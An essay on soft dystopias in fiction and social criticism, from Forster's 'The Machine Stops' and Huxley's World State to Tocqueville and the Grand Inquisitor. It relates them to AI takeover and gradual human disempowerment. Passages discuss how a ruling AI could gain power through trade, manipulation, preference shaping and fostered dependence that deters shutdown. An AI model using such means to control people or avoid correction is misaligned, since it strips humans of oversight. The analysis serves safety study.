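# Soft Dystopias: Control Through Comfort in Fiction and Social Criticism, and What Would Carry Over to Rule by AI

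## What a soft dystopia is and where the idea came from

A dystopia is an imagined society that its author wants readers to find bad. In a soft dystopia, people stay in their place mainly because they are comfortable, entertained or protected, and only slightly because they are afraid. The standard example of the opposite kind is George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), in which a ruling Party spies on its members, rewrites the past and tortures doubters until they love its leader, Big Brother. Huxley (1932) had earlier imagined, in *Brave New World*, a state with just as much control over its citizens, most of whom would see nothing to escape from. The novelist Margaret Atwood, in her introduction to Huxley's novel, calls this "a different and softer form of totalitarianism".

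The definition needs the word "mainly" because even Huxley's state uses some coercion, such as exiling nonconformists to Iceland. Atwood also remarks that *Brave New World* is a utopia or a dystopia depending on your point of view, since its inhabitants are beautiful, secure and free of disease. Hardly anyone could say that of Orwell's London. A writer of soft dystopias therefore has the awkward job of convincing readers of a loss that most of the characters do not feel.

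### Four works

In *The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909), people live underground, each alone in a small hexagonal room where the Machine delivers food, music, medicine and conversation at the press of a button. Vashti, who lectures on music to an audience she never meets, is happy there, while her son Kuno climbs out to see the surface. Some years later the Machine breaks down, and the people who depend on it die.

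Huxley's World State grows its babies in bottles, fits them to a caste, and keeps the adults cheerful with shopping, casual sex and a drug called soma. John, who grew up on a reservation outside this civilisation and learned from reading Shakespeare, comes to London and hates it. He argues about it with one of the state's rulers and eventually hangs himself.

At the start of Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands", published in *Astounding Science Fiction* in July 1947, a small-town robot dealer named Underhill finds a new competitor on his walk home. The competitor's sleek black robots run their own showroom, offer free home trials and carry the motto "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". They soon do all the work and forbid anything that might hurt anyone. The Kirkus review of *The Humanoids*, a volume that combines the story with its sequel, describes them enforcing their rule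 "gently, impartially, and implacably".

In *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985), a work of social criticism, the American media scholar Neil Postman argued that television had turned politics, news, religion and schooling into forms of entertainment. He thought Huxley had seen the danger to America better than Orwell, because censorship is unnecessary when the public is busy amusing itself.

### The ancestors

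The idea is older than any of these. Alexis de Tocqueville, a French political writer, toured the United States in the early 1830s. Near the end of the second part of *Democracy in America*, published in 1840, he asks what sort of despotism democratic nations should fear. He starts by comparing it with Rome. The emperors had unchecked power and often used it to rob and kill, but most of daily life lay outside their reach, so their tyranny crushed a few people and barely touched the rest. Tocqueville expected a modern despotism to reach everybody, gently, and "degrade men without tormenting them".

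He expected gentle rule because of equality. Where nobody has much wealth or power, he thought, passions stay small, manners soften, and the ruler becomes moderate too. He accepted that democratic governments might turn cruel in moments of great danger, but thought such crises would be "rare and brief". The history of Europe in the 1930s and 1940s is strong evidence against that part of his forecast.

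The part of Tocqueville's argument that has lasted is his account of how gentle rule does harm. He pictures a crowd of equal people, each absorbed in small pleasures and a few friends, and over them "an immense and tutelary power" that looks after their security, supplies their needs and manages their main concerns. It would resemble a parent if it aimed to prepare them for adulthood, but it tries to keep them in "perpetual childhood". No single act of this power is outrageous, but each service makes it a little less useful for people to decide things for themselves, and their ability to decide weakens from lack of practice. This is why Tocqueville ranks freedom in small matters above freedom in great ones. A rare harsh command falls on few people and lets them notice that they are under orders, while petty regulation frustrates everyone daily without quite provoking a revolt.

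Tocqueville did not think elections would cure this. In his view, people want both to be led and to stay free, so they elect their guardian and console themselves that they chose him. He called this far better than having an unaccountable master. But he doubted that people who had given up running their own affairs could choose good rulers, and he expected the nation either to build freer institutions or soon to submit to a single master. His preferred safeguards were elected local bodies, private associations, a free press and strong courts, all of which give a lone citizen support when he resists.

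Tocqueville's citizens drift into this condition, but in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880), Ivan Karamazov argues that people beg for it. He does so through a story he has invented and recites to his brother Alyosha. In the story, Christ returns to Seville at the height of the Inquisition and raises a dead child outside the cathedral. The Grand Inquisitor, a cardinal of almost ninety who burned nearly a hundred heretics the day before, has him arrested and comes to his cell that night to explain why the Church does not want him back.

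The Inquisitor bases his argument on the devil's temptations of Christ in the wilderness. Christ refused to turn stones into bread because he did not want to buy obedience. The Inquisitor thinks this was cruel to ordinary people, who will never share bread fairly while they are free and will eventually say, "Make us your slaves, but feed us." He admits that bread is not enough, because a man with plenty to eat and nothing to live for would rather die, and will leave whoever feeds him for whoever captures his conscience. A ruler must therefore control both bread and conscience, using "miracle, mystery and authority" to hold the conscience. In exchange, people escape the agony of deciding for themselves. The Church will answer every private trouble, permit sins and take the punishment for them, and decide who may have children. Thousands of millions will live as happy infants, while the hundred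 thousand who rule them will be unhappy, because only they know that there is nothing after death.

The scheme has one detail sharper than anything in Tocqueville. The people will see clearly that their rulers are only taking the people's own bread and handing it back, yet they will be more grateful for being given it than for the bread itself.

Alyosha objects that no such sorrowing benefactors exist, only men who want power. Ivan replies that one sincere man at the head of the movement would be enough. Neither wins the argument. The prisoner answers the Inquisitor's long speech only with a kiss, and the old man lets him go but keeps his opinion. Alyosha could also have objected that all the evidence that people want this bargain comes from the Inquisitor himself. The Inquisitor burns dissenters, and the crowd makes way for his guards out of fear, so his rule never depends on comfort alone.

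In H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine* (1895), a traveller reaches the year 802,701 and finds the Eloi, small, pretty people who play in the sun and lose interest in everything within minutes. Atwood calls them "social butterflies". He first theorizes that humanity solved its problems and grew feeble because it had nothing left to struggle against. Later he discovers the Morlocks, who live underground, tend the machinery, keep the Eloi clothed and come up at night to eat them. His first theory is a warning that ease may ruin people over many generations without anyone intending it, and the discovery of the Morlocks adds that good treatment is poor evidence of what the keeper wants.

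Yevgeny Zamyatin, a Russian engineer and novelist, wrote *We* in 1920 and 1921, and it was first published in English in New York in 1924. Its citizens have numbers instead of names. They live behind a wall in glass apartments, follow one timetable, and may lower the blinds only for an hour of sex, for which the One State issues tickets. The One State is harsher than anything Tocqueville had in mind, with secret police, public executions and finally surgery on its citizens. The novel is still an ancestor of the soft dystopia because of how the citizens defend their state. A state poet retells the story of Eden as a choice between happiness without freedom and freedom without happiness, and he credits the One State with restoring the happiness. The Inquisitor offers the same bargain, but on behalf of priests rather than engineers.

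### Who is doing the ruling

These societies look alike to people living comfortably in them, but they differ in who holds power, and that determines what anyone could do about it.

In *Brave New World* a small group of Controllers rules through comfort. They know what they have suppressed and why, and they could in principle choose another method. The Inquisitor is a similar ruler, though he would say he acts from love. The old remedies at least make sense against such rulers, because people can expose them, persuade them or remove them from power.

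Williamson's robots are well-meaning guardians, with no hidden purpose behind their motto for anyone to expose. Appealing to their good will doesn't help Underhill because he already has it, and his trouble comes from what they think it requires.

Forster and Postman describe a system with no ruler. Forster has a Central Committee, but it only announces changes, and he writes that it no more caused them than kings caused the wars of their age. When the beds fail to appear one night, the people wrongly decide that somebody must be "trying to make himself king". Postman's television works in much the same way. Broadcasters supply what viewers will watch, viewers watch it, and public life changes without anyone having proposed it. Tocqueville's elected guardian falls somewhere between Williamson's version and Forster's.

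The differences carry over to AI. A Huxley-style ruler would have to be either an AI with its own purposes or people using an AI. A Williamson-style guardian needs only an AI that pursues the good its makers chose, but further than they intended. Forster's kind of soft dystopia needs neither, because ordinary companies and willing customers could build it.

### Domination, disempowerment and rule by AI

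Soft dystopias involve two kinds of power, which the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales separates in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024). *Power over* is the ability to get people to do what they otherwise would not do, while *power to* is the capacity to do a broad range of things, including building a good life.

Power over someone is not always bad. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their good. He calls power over others domination when it is illegitimate, and mostly leaves open what makes it illegitimate. A more specific definition is useful for soft dystopias. Under it, domination is being subject to a power that can interfere in your life and that you cannot check or remove, whether or not it treats you well. The coach's players can quit, but Underhill cannot dismiss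 the robots, so they dominate him even on an afternoon when they forbid nothing. The definition follows the philosopher Philip Pettit, whom Bales cites, in counting the ability to control as enough for domination, even if nobody uses it.

Disempowerment is humanity's loss of the ability to steer its own future, with or without physical harm. Bales has a narrower word for this, *disenfranchisement*, and keeps it apart from *incapacitation*, by which he means people losing the capacity to make a good life from day to day. Soft dystopias are the cases where the two come apart most visibly. Huxley's citizens have no say in where their civilisation is going, yet they get through an ordinary Tuesday very pleasantly. (Whether that counts as a good life is another matter.)

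Bales uses the distinction to argue that powerful AI systems would not necessarily make people powerless. Dominating others requires their subjection, but one side can gain power to do things without the other side losing any. A researcher who cures cancer gains wealth and options, and the patients gain too. So a very capable AI disempowers people only if something further happens, such as the AI using its abilities to control them or taking resources they need.

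Bales thinks whether that would happen depends on unsettled empirical claims. One is whether AI systems will have goals so large in scale that no amount of resources satisfies them. Another concerns a middle range of ability that he calls the Goldilocks zone. An AI below that range could not control people, while one far above it would have little reason to, since it would neither need their labour nor fear their interference. He guesses that AI will not seek power without limit, but concludes that the question remains open.

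He also gives a reason to expect soft methods if an AI did want control. Force invites retaliation, perhaps with the help of AI systems that people still command, so trade may be an easier way to get labour and avoid trouble. Economic levers and social manipulation might then give an AI power over people without violence. In a footnote he adds that an AI might steer civilisation by shaping what people want and believe. He does not count this as disenfranchisement, though he thinks it raises similar issues. Most of the methods of control in the four works are the kind this footnote describes.

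Rule by AI means AI systems making the decisions that bind a society, whether they took that role or people handed it to them. It covers both takeover, the active seizure of power that is Bales's main subject, and the end point of gradual disempowerment, where people lose the same power in small steps as AI replaces them in work, government and culture. A parliament could reach that point through ordinary votes, by letting an AI system set taxes, then prison sentences, then the parliament's own budget. The term excludes a dictator who uses AI to watch his subjects, because a person still decides, and a chatbot that millions consult, because nobody has to obey it. An official who signs every AI recommendation and could not explain how to refuse one is a harder case, but it seems fairer to say that the AI rules there.

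### When a device transfers

A method of control that works in a story may not work in reality. It would carry over to rule by AI if AI has a real counterpart to it, a ruling AI would have reason to use it, and it would work even on people who resist.

In a deliberately silly story, a king keeps his town quiet by giving everyone free cake on Sundays. An AI that ran the bakeries and delivery vans could do the same. It might have reason to if cake is cheap and a contented town is less likely to switch it off, though an AI with nothing to fear from the town would not need to. But the trick does not transfer, because the cake would not hold anyone who resisted. A woman who wants her vote back can eat the cake and keep asking for the vote, or she can send the cake back and bake her own.

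The question about a ruler's reasons has to change for cases like Forster's, where there is no ruler. If the town's cake came from forty competing bakeries with no king behind them, we would ask instead whether profit, habit or whatever else keeps the bakeries baking would go on producing the same effect.

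## Dependence: Forster's Machine supplies everything and nobody understands it

The woman who wanted her vote back could refuse the king's cake and bake her own. Nobody in "The Machine Stops" has that option, because the Machine supplies the air as well as the food. Forster spends much of the story on how people became this dependent. They did so in small steps, most of which made the earlier ones harder to undo.

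### From buttons to tenth-hand ideas

Vashti's room has buttons for food, clothing, music and literature, and one that raises a bath out of the floor. If she doesn't know which button to press, she looks it up in the Book of the Machine, a manual with instructions for every contingency. The service has small flaws. Her bed is too big for her, but beds are the same size all over the world, and offering a second size would mean vast alterations to the Machine. The screen on which she sees her son gives a general idea of his face without the finer expressions. Forster writes that people had long ago settled for "good enough". So even at its best, the Machine satisfies everyone partly because they have stopped wanting what it cannot provide.

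People also grow physically weak. Vashti has no teeth or hair, and a motorised chair carries her across the room. On the way to an air-ship, a fellow passenger drops his copy of the Book. At home the floor would have lifted it back to him, but the gangway has no such mechanism, so he feels the muscles of his arm to see how they have failed him, and the other passengers walk over the pages. This weakness could have begun as a side effect of ease, but the society now requires it, examining every newborn and destroying those who promise to be strong. The narrator explains, with heavy irony, that an athlete would only have been miserable, longing for trees to climb and rivers to swim in.

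People then come to dislike whatever they can no longer handle. When Vashti first opens her door to visit Kuno, she sees the tunnel outside and shrinks back into her room. On the air-ship she swerves to keep a beam of sunlight off her face, and the attendant puts out a hand to steady her. Vashti is outraged at the touch, and the attendant apologises for not having let her fall. As they fly over the Himalayas, Vashti asks the attendant to cover the window because the mountains give her no ideas. The ship has many skylights because its builders lived when people still wanted to look out. The current passengers find them a nuisance, though nobody has forbidden them to look.

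By the time the Central Committee abolishes respirators, the masks that let people breathe on the surface, hardly anyone minds. Only a few lecturers complain, because they have lost access to their subject. They give in when they find that a lecture on the sea is just as stimulating if they compile it from earlier ones.

One of the most advanced lecturers then turns this makeshift into a principle, to tremendous applause. He warns his audience against first-hand ideas, which he says are only physical impressions. Instead of studying the French Revolution, they should study what he thinks Enicharmon thought Urizen thought, and so on back through Carlyle to Mirabeau, who was there.

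The passage is funny, but losing the respirators also removes a way of finding out that the system is wrong. Kuno had already told his mother that he had seen someone living on the surface. She asked whether any air-ship had detected such people or any lecturer had dealt with them, and since none had, she decided he was mad. Without respirators, nobody can go up and check his claim.

After the lecture, people who had worshipped the Machine in private begin to do so openly. Vashti had been kissing her Book for years, half ashamed, and now the Book contains prayers. People ask the lifts or the optic plates to intercede for them, and those who pray to the repair system are not very likely to inspect it. Believers carefully avoid the word "religion", and in theory they still hold that human beings made the Machine as a tool.

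### Complaints and repairs

The people who designed the Machine left full directions when they died, but each of their successors mastered only a part of them. Forster writes that the better a man knew his own duties, the less he understood his neighbour's, and that no one understood the whole Machine.

Nobody understands the whole Machine, but this is less damning than it sounds, because the same is true of any large modern economy. No one person in a hospital can perform surgery, repair the scanner and run the payroll. The hospital still works because, for each part, somebody can tell when it is failing and get it fixed, an ability that Forster's society loses.

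Vashti complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus about gasping sighs in her symphonies, and it promises to put the problem right shortly. When it doesn't, she threatens to go to the Central Committee. But the Central Committee receives no personal complaints, so she must complain about the Mending Apparatus through its own committee. She asks whether others have complained. The question is "unmechanical", and the committee refuses to answer.

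She soon gets an answer anyway, from a friend who has been hearing a jarring noise and has complained too. People in the story know about one another's troubles, but each files a separate complaint and waits. The blog TeachPrivacy, whose author thinks we are well on our way to Forster's dystopia, quotes the legal scholars Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey on a similar danger. They argue that AI systems isolate people and so deprive institutions of the solidarity they need to debate and adapt. The story supports a narrower version of this. Vashti knows several thousand people and talks to them all day, but they have nothing to do together. Tocqueville wanted private associations to fill that gap.

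Meanwhile everyone gets used to the defects and stops reporting them. Vashti comes to hear the sighs as part of the melody, and people put up with mouldy artificial fruit, stinking bath water and bad rhymes from the poetry machine. Only the failure of the beds provokes real anger, since nobody can adapt to going without sleep. The committee then confesses that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending, and the lecturer on the French Revolution asks the public to be patient with it because it has treated them so well in the past.

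After that the light dims and the air turns foul. The authorities ask the inhabitants of Sumatra to learn how the central power station in France works. Finally the communication system fails everywhere at once. Thousands who have heard the Machine's hum since birth die from the shock of silence, and the others die in the dark.

### Control without a controller

In Forster's story, the Central Committee announces the big changes but does not cause them. It yields to "some invincible pressure, which came no one knew whither", and Forster says it is convenient to call this progress.

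The story gives examples of this pressure. Air-ships cross the sky empty because keeping them running is easier than stopping them. Beds come in one size because a second would be a lot of trouble, and respirators are abolished because few people want them. In each case it is easiest to fit in with how the Machine already works, and nobody has to intend the combined result.

The Committee does have some power. It refuses Kuno permission to become a father because he is not a type the Machine wants to pass on, and it threatens him with expulsion to the surface. It can punish one man effectively, but the story gives no sign that it could redesign the beds the Machine provides.

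*A Novel Predicted A.I., Zoom, the Internet*, a post on the literature blog Better Living Through Beowulf, reasonably objects that Forster is so focused on technology that he leaves out the men who run the Machine. It quotes another writer, Olear, who worries that the Machine of 2025 has greedy owners. Existing AI does differ from the story in this way. Companies own the leading models, identifiable people decide when to release them, and governments can summon and question those people. Reading Forster as proof that nobody is responsible for AI would wrongly excuse them.

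But owners can be under pressure too. An executive who thinks her company is automating too fast has less freedom to slow down if she expects that a rival would then take her customers.

### Gradual disempowerment

That kind of pressure is central to an argument that AI could bring about something like Forster's world without anyone planning it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) start from the observation that economies, cultures and states mostly give people roughly what they want. They call this alignment, but don't mean that the results are just.

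They think two things keep these systems serving people's interests. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and the systems need people to do the work. The second influence may matter more, they think, though it is hard to notice because it has never been absent. For example, someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want wages, and she has money to spend because somebody wants her work. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed around 60% for over a century.

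The same goes for governments, which need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. That need gave them reasons to build schools and extend political rights, and it means the people enforcing an order can refuse it. States that live mainly on oil revenue depend less on their citizens.

AI that does most of the work would weaken both kinds of influence. People without wages have less to spend, and a strike poses little threat to an employer who can replace the strikers overnight. A government that taxes AI profits has less reason to care whether its citizens are educated or pleased with it. Where a system already rewards something bad for people, such as addictive media, AI would pursue the reward more effectively than people do.

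Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one system to correct another can create a new dependence. If AI takes the jobs, the state can tax the AI companies and pay everybody an income. This solves the poverty, but the state used to depend on its citizens for money, and now the citizens depend on the state. They call this shifting the burden. They expect that if the economy, culture and government all drift in the same direction, people will end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and in the worst case unable to keep themselves alive. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) classes this outcome as a loss of control similar to the takeovers that Bales discusses, even though here nobody seizes power.

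Competition would push people to go along with this. Firms that insist on close human oversight would lose ground to firms that don't, and countries would face a similar choice about their armies and administrations. Even before the AI is good enough, students and employers who expect a machine to take over a skill have less reason to pay for developing it, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes the machine necessary. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that at that point there would be "basically no alpha in humans". Alpha is investors' slang for a better return than the market gives, and he meant that investors would ask why they were putting money into human skills at all.

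According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, people will probably compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete directly against AI agents. If those teams win because they are faster, but their work no longer reflects the values of their human members, important work will drift away from what people want even though it still carries a person's name.

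For most of the story Vashti is in what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, where people may live well but have less and less say. By the end she is in absolute disempowerment, where people cannot meet their basic needs. Forster's Machine covers the whole earth and has no rival, and he blames humanity's "desire for comfort" for the outcome. Kulveit and colleagues instead put much of the blame on competition, which is more worrying because it constrains even people who dislike where it leads. Managers who agreed with Forster would still have to automate if their competitors did.

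Forster and Kulveit and colleagues agree almost exactly on the value of being needed. Kuno tells his mother that people exist only as blood corpuscles in the Machine's arteries, and that "if it could work without us, it would let us die". Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the cruellest regimes in history relied on people, which left those people some influence and eventually brought down systems that failed to support basic needs. Forster's Machine still relies on people in this way, and it collapses on them after they have decayed so far that none of them can mend it.

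### Objections to the argument

Dependence alone is not disempowerment, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes explicit. By its definition, permanent disempowerment requires people to lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and also to lose, for good, every realistic means of regaining it. Most city dwellers depend completely on water pipes they could not repair, but they can still vote out the council that runs them. In Forster's story, people lose the means of regaining control long before the collapse, perhaps when the respirators are abolished.

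Kulveit and colleagues have a harder time showing that people would lose the means to reverse course. They suggest that AI could let a state predict and shut down unrest before it begins, which would remove revolution as a last resort. That is plausible but conjectural. They also say that people can still intervene, and propose measuring human influence, limiting AI influence and strengthening democratic processes. They are not very hopeful about the limits, because the more money a limit costs, the harder people will try to get round it, and they say flatly that no one has a concrete, plausible plan.

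Another criticism, made in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume, openly or not, that AI keeps improving without interruption while human influence fades. That assumption needs defending if AI progress depends on the people whose influence is fading. Forster instead imagined the technology declining along with the people who look after it.

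### Learning when nobody has to

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long worried about AI, used Forster's story as a warning before the current systems existed. Discussing his book *Human Compatible* (2019) with 80,000 Hours, he called the story "a pretty good exploration" of a society that has lost its purpose. He joked that Forster had invented the online course in 1909, since his characters do little except give and listen to lectures.

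Russell estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent. He thinks they did it mainly because civilisation would otherwise have fallen apart, and that grades, accolades and Nobel prizes developed around that need. If machines remove the need, he thinks the culture of learning might decay very quickly unless people protect it. He lists this decay with nuclear war and climate change as another kind of disaster.

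People learn plenty of things they don't need, and they still study chess even though computers have beaten the best players for decades. But a society could still love learning and lose the particular skills it depends on, since very few people take up sewage engineering as a hobby. In Forster's story, Vashti is a keen learner who attends lectures every day. Yet when Kuno works out on the surface how much daylight he has left, he remarks that this is the first useful thing he has ever got from a lecture.

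Russell's remedy is a machine that sometimes refuses to help, as a parent eventually stops tying a child's shoelaces. It would refuse because people, in the long run, do not want to be feeble. This is the parent who prepares a child for adulthood, whom Tocqueville contrasted with his tutelary power. But a person in the machine's care could not easily tell which kind of parent it was. The remedy also faces the competition that Kulveit and colleagues describe, since an assistant that sometimes refuses to help will lose customers to one that doesn't.

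### Do people lose skills when AI helps them?

There is some evidence on this now, from settings much smaller than a civilisation.

Four endoscopy centres in Poland began using AI in late 2021 to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. The doctors then did some examinations with the AI and some without. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it arrived and the three months after, covering 1,443 patients and 19 experienced doctors. The share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. A drop of about a fifth is large for three months, but the researchers did not assign patients at random, so a change in the patients or a heavier workload could explain part of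 it.

In a randomised experiment, Shen and Tamkin (*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 2026) asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a software library they had not used before. Half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without it, and the AI group averaged 50% against 67% for the others. The AI group had finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be chance. Quiz scores seemed to depend a great deal on how people used the assistant. Those who had it write the code for them tended to score under 40%, while those who asked it to explain the concepts scored 65% or more.

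The writing study got the most attention and is the weakest of the three. For *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) measured the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just produced, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. The ChatGPT users' brain activity also showed weaker connections between regions. But people naturally struggle to quote sentences they did not compose, and a brain working less hard while a tool does the job is not in itself damage.

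Only the colonoscopy study measured the decline of a skill that people already had. In the programming experiment, people failed to learn one, which may matter more over a generation, since a society can lose a skill without any individual forgetting it. None of the three shows that the loss is permanent. *Who's in Charge?* is right that deferring to an assistant is not a problem in itself. For example, a patient can reasonably trust her pharmacist as long as pharmacists know their job.

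AI companies are an interesting place to ask whether people still understand the work they hand to machines. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged into its own systems in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This is the company's own figure, and it doesn't measure how well engineers understand the code. An engineer who typed none of a program may have specified it, read it closely and tested it, or she may have approved it because it seemed to work. The programming experiment suggests that the difference in understanding between these two approaches is large.

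### If the Machine could mend itself

Dependence on AI already exists in an early form. Convenience and competition would keep it growing even if no ruler wanted it. A ruling AI with aims of its own would still have reason to encourage it, since people hesitate to switch off whatever runs their hospitals and power stations. Even if the AI were perfectly corrigible, meaning ready to let people correct it or shut it down, nobody would dare to shut it down.

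Dependence that had gone far enough would also control people who resist. Kuno hates the Machine but needs its respirator, clothes and food tablets to escape from it. Dependence is weaker early on, and someone who dislikes an AI tool in 2026 can usually give it up, though her work will suffer somewhat. Leaving becomes harder as the alternatives disappear, which is why the quiet abolition of the respirators matters more than any threat in the story.

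Forster's Machine, though, can control people through dependence only until its repair system fails, because no one is left who can repair it. An AI that could maintain itself would remove that limit. Its people would not suffocate in the tunnels, but they would lose the bargaining power that comes from doing the repairs, and the order would have no natural end.

Kuno's guess that the Machine would then let them die does not quite follow. A machine built to feed people might go on feeding them even if it didn't need them. It would stop only if its purpose changed or something else made better use of the food, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that competition would cause one or the other. So people's survival under a self-maintaining AI would depend on the AI's purpose, and by then they might no longer be able to change it.

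For now AI is a long way from this, mostly for physical reasons. Writing software is only part of keeping an AI system running. The system also needs chips, which a small number of factories make, and buildings that people wire, cool and connect to power stations maintained by other people. Until robots can do that work, AI, like Forster's Machine, cannot run without people.

That is less reassuring than it sounds, because Forster's Machine also needed competent people, and it failed for lack of them. AI could fail the same way if it still needs human repairers but gives fewer and fewer people a reason to become one. The obvious precaution is to make people practise without AI, but they may need a lot of practice. The Polish doctors did 648 colonoscopies without AI in the three months after it was introduced, and their detection rate still fell.

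## Conditioning: Huxley's World State makes people want what they get

In Forster's "The Machine Stops," Vashti finds the Himalayas dull because the generations before her stopped going outside. Nobody intended her to feel this way. Huxley's World State deliberately makes people dislike the countryside by giving them electric shocks through the nursery floor as infants, and the official in charge can explain how this helps the economy.

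*Brave New World* begins with that official, the Director of the Central London Hatchery and Conditioning Centre, showing students round the building. The Centre practises preference shaping, which means changing what people want rather than giving them what they already want. Its main method is conditioning, which is training from infancy that fixes what a person likes, fears and thinks normal. The tour follows the production line, so the students see the steps in roughly the order a citizen goes through them.

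### The production line

Workers fertilise human eggs in glass containers and sort them by caste. An egg meant for the Alphas or Betas, the upper castes, grows into one person. Eggs meant for Gammas, Deltas and Epsilons go through Bokanovsky's Process, which uses X-rays, cold and alcohol to make an egg split into buds. Each bud becomes a complete embryo, so one egg yields between eight and 96 identical people, with 72 considered a good average.

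When a student asks what the advantage is, the Director tells him to picture 96 identical twins working 96 identical machines. A factory manager with such a staff knows exactly what each worker can do. Presumably the twins are also easier to condition, since a lesson that works on one should work on the other 95.

The embryos then spend 267 days in bottles on a slow conveyor belt. For the lower castes, a mechanic slows the pump that circulates the artificial blood, and the shortage of oxygen stunts first the brain and then the skeleton. The resulting workers are too dim to want a better job. A scientist in Mombasa went too far and bred people who are full-grown at six and a half, which would save years of feeding them before they could work, but they are too stupid even for Epsilon jobs.

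Embryos bound for the tropics pass through alternating hot and cool tunnels, and in the cool ones they also get unpleasant doses of X-rays. They come out of the bottle with a horror of cold, and the staff upstairs later teach them to love heat. A steel worker conditioned this way will not want to move somewhere cold. The Director says the secret of happiness and virtue is "liking what you've got to do", and the whole building works on that principle.

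Upstairs, nurses set eight-month-old Deltas on the floor near bowls of roses and open picture books. The babies crawl towards them, squealing with excitement. Then the Head Nurse presses a lever that sets off an explosion, a siren and alarm bells. A second lever runs electricity through the floor. When the nurses offer the roses and books again, the babies shrink away howling. The Director says that after two hundred such lessons they will hate books and flowers for life.

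The students understand why Deltas are conditioned to hate books. A Delta who reads wastes the community's time and might come across something that undoes his conditioning. But one student can't see the harm in flowers. The Director explains that the state used to teach the lower castes to love nature so that they would keep travelling to the country and paying for transport. They did, but they bought nothing else once they got there. The planners therefore switched to making them hate the country and love country sports that need elaborate equipment. Within about a century, the lower castes went from sincerely loving the countryside to sincerely loathing it because the planners needed to sell them more than transport.

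Early conditioning is the harshest part of this soft dystopia. The World State inflicts its pain on children too young to remember it, which is partly why it can treat them so gently later.

Shocks can make a child fear an object, but they can't teach him what to think of other people, so the Centre also uses sleep-teaching, or hypnopaedia. It was discovered when a boy called Reuben, whose parents had left the radio on, woke up reciting a lecture by George Bernard Shaw without understanding a word. Educators then tried to teach facts this way. A child called Tommy could recite in the morning that the Nile is the longest river in Africa, but he burst into tears when asked which river was the longest. The state concluded that sleep-teaching is useless for anything a person has to understand but excellent for morals, which the Director thinks should never be rational.

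Eighty Beta children sleep in a dormitory while a voice under each pillow tells them that Alphas work frightfully hard, that Deltas and Epsilons are stupid and wear nasty colours, and that it is lovely to be a Beta. They will hear this 120 times a session, three sessions a week, for thirty months, or about 47,000 times. The lesson removes envy, since a Beta who pities the people above her and despises those below has no reason to want anyone else's place.

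A government can make people content by giving them more of what they want, or by conditioning them to want what they will get anyway. Huxley's World State conditions its citizens in advance, so if it surveyed them, they would truthfully say they were very happy.

### Huxley on which techniques work

In his foreword to the 1946 edition of *Brave New World*, Huxley expected future dictatorships to differ from recent ones, because he considered clubs and firing squads inefficient. In an efficient totalitarian state, the rulers would not have to coerce their subjects, "because they love their servitude". He thought the propaganda of his own day was a long way from achieving this, and that it worked best when it kept quiet about awkward subjects. He had little faith in schools either. The Jesuits had boasted that schooling a child let them answer for the man's religious opinions, yet their pupil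 Voltaire became a fierce critic of the Church.

Huxley predicted that governments would sponsor vast research into what they would call "the problem of happiness", meaning how to make people love their servitude. Subjects would first need economic security, but people soon take security for granted, so rulers would also need four discoveries. The first was a much better technique of suggestion, beginning with infant conditioning and continuing with drugs. The second was a science of human differences good enough to put everyone in the right job, because misfits have dangerous thoughts and spread them to other people. The third was a safer and more enjoyable substitute for alcohol, like the novel's soma. The fourth, which would take generations of work, was a foolproof system of eugenics to standardise the population. He thought the whole horror might arrive within a century.

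Twelve years later, *Brave New World Revisited* (Huxley, 1958) reviewed the techniques one at a time and dropped the hatchery. Huxley wrote that human beings would go on "breeding at random" for a long time, so rulers would have to control people after birth. He thought they would rely more on reward than on punishment, since punishment stops unwanted behavior only for a while and often has ugly side effects.

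Huxley took Hitler seriously as a technician of propaganda. A few slogans could move millions if they were repeated endlessly to an excited crowd, preferably in the evening when people were tired. Advertisers use gentler means. They find a wish that people already have, such as to be attractive, and link it to a product such as a jar of lanolin. By this account, most advertising redirects desires rather than creating them. Huxley worried more about children. He quoted an advertising enthusiast who looked forward to conditioning ten million of them to buy a firm's product as adults, the way soldiers respond to a command.

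Huxley thought brainwashing worked, but only as a stopgap. It was based on the physiologist Ivan Pavlov's finding that dogs under prolonged stress break down and then pick up new habits unusually easily. Huxley reported that Chinese captors had used hunger, fear and humiliation on American prisoners in the Korean War, and that by the official count one in seven had collaborated seriously. The count is poor evidence for his claim, because it records what frightened men did in a camp and shows little about what they wanted once they were home. He also reported that the Chinese Communists' training of their own organisers drove as many as a fifth of them into severe mental illness. He expected the rulers of a well-established dictatorship to find these methods absurdly crude, since people conditioned from infancy would never need converting.

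The evidence on sleep-teaching was mixed. The psychologists Charles Simon and William Emmons reviewed ten studies in 1955 and could not confirm that anybody learned while properly asleep. But Huxley accepted research suggesting that people in light sleep take in suggestions about as readily as people under hypnosis, and he concluded that the method worked, especially on children. His figures are weak here too. They came from a maker of sleep-teaching records, who had a commercial interest in the method and told him that about 20% of customers were enthusiastic and 8% wanted their money back.

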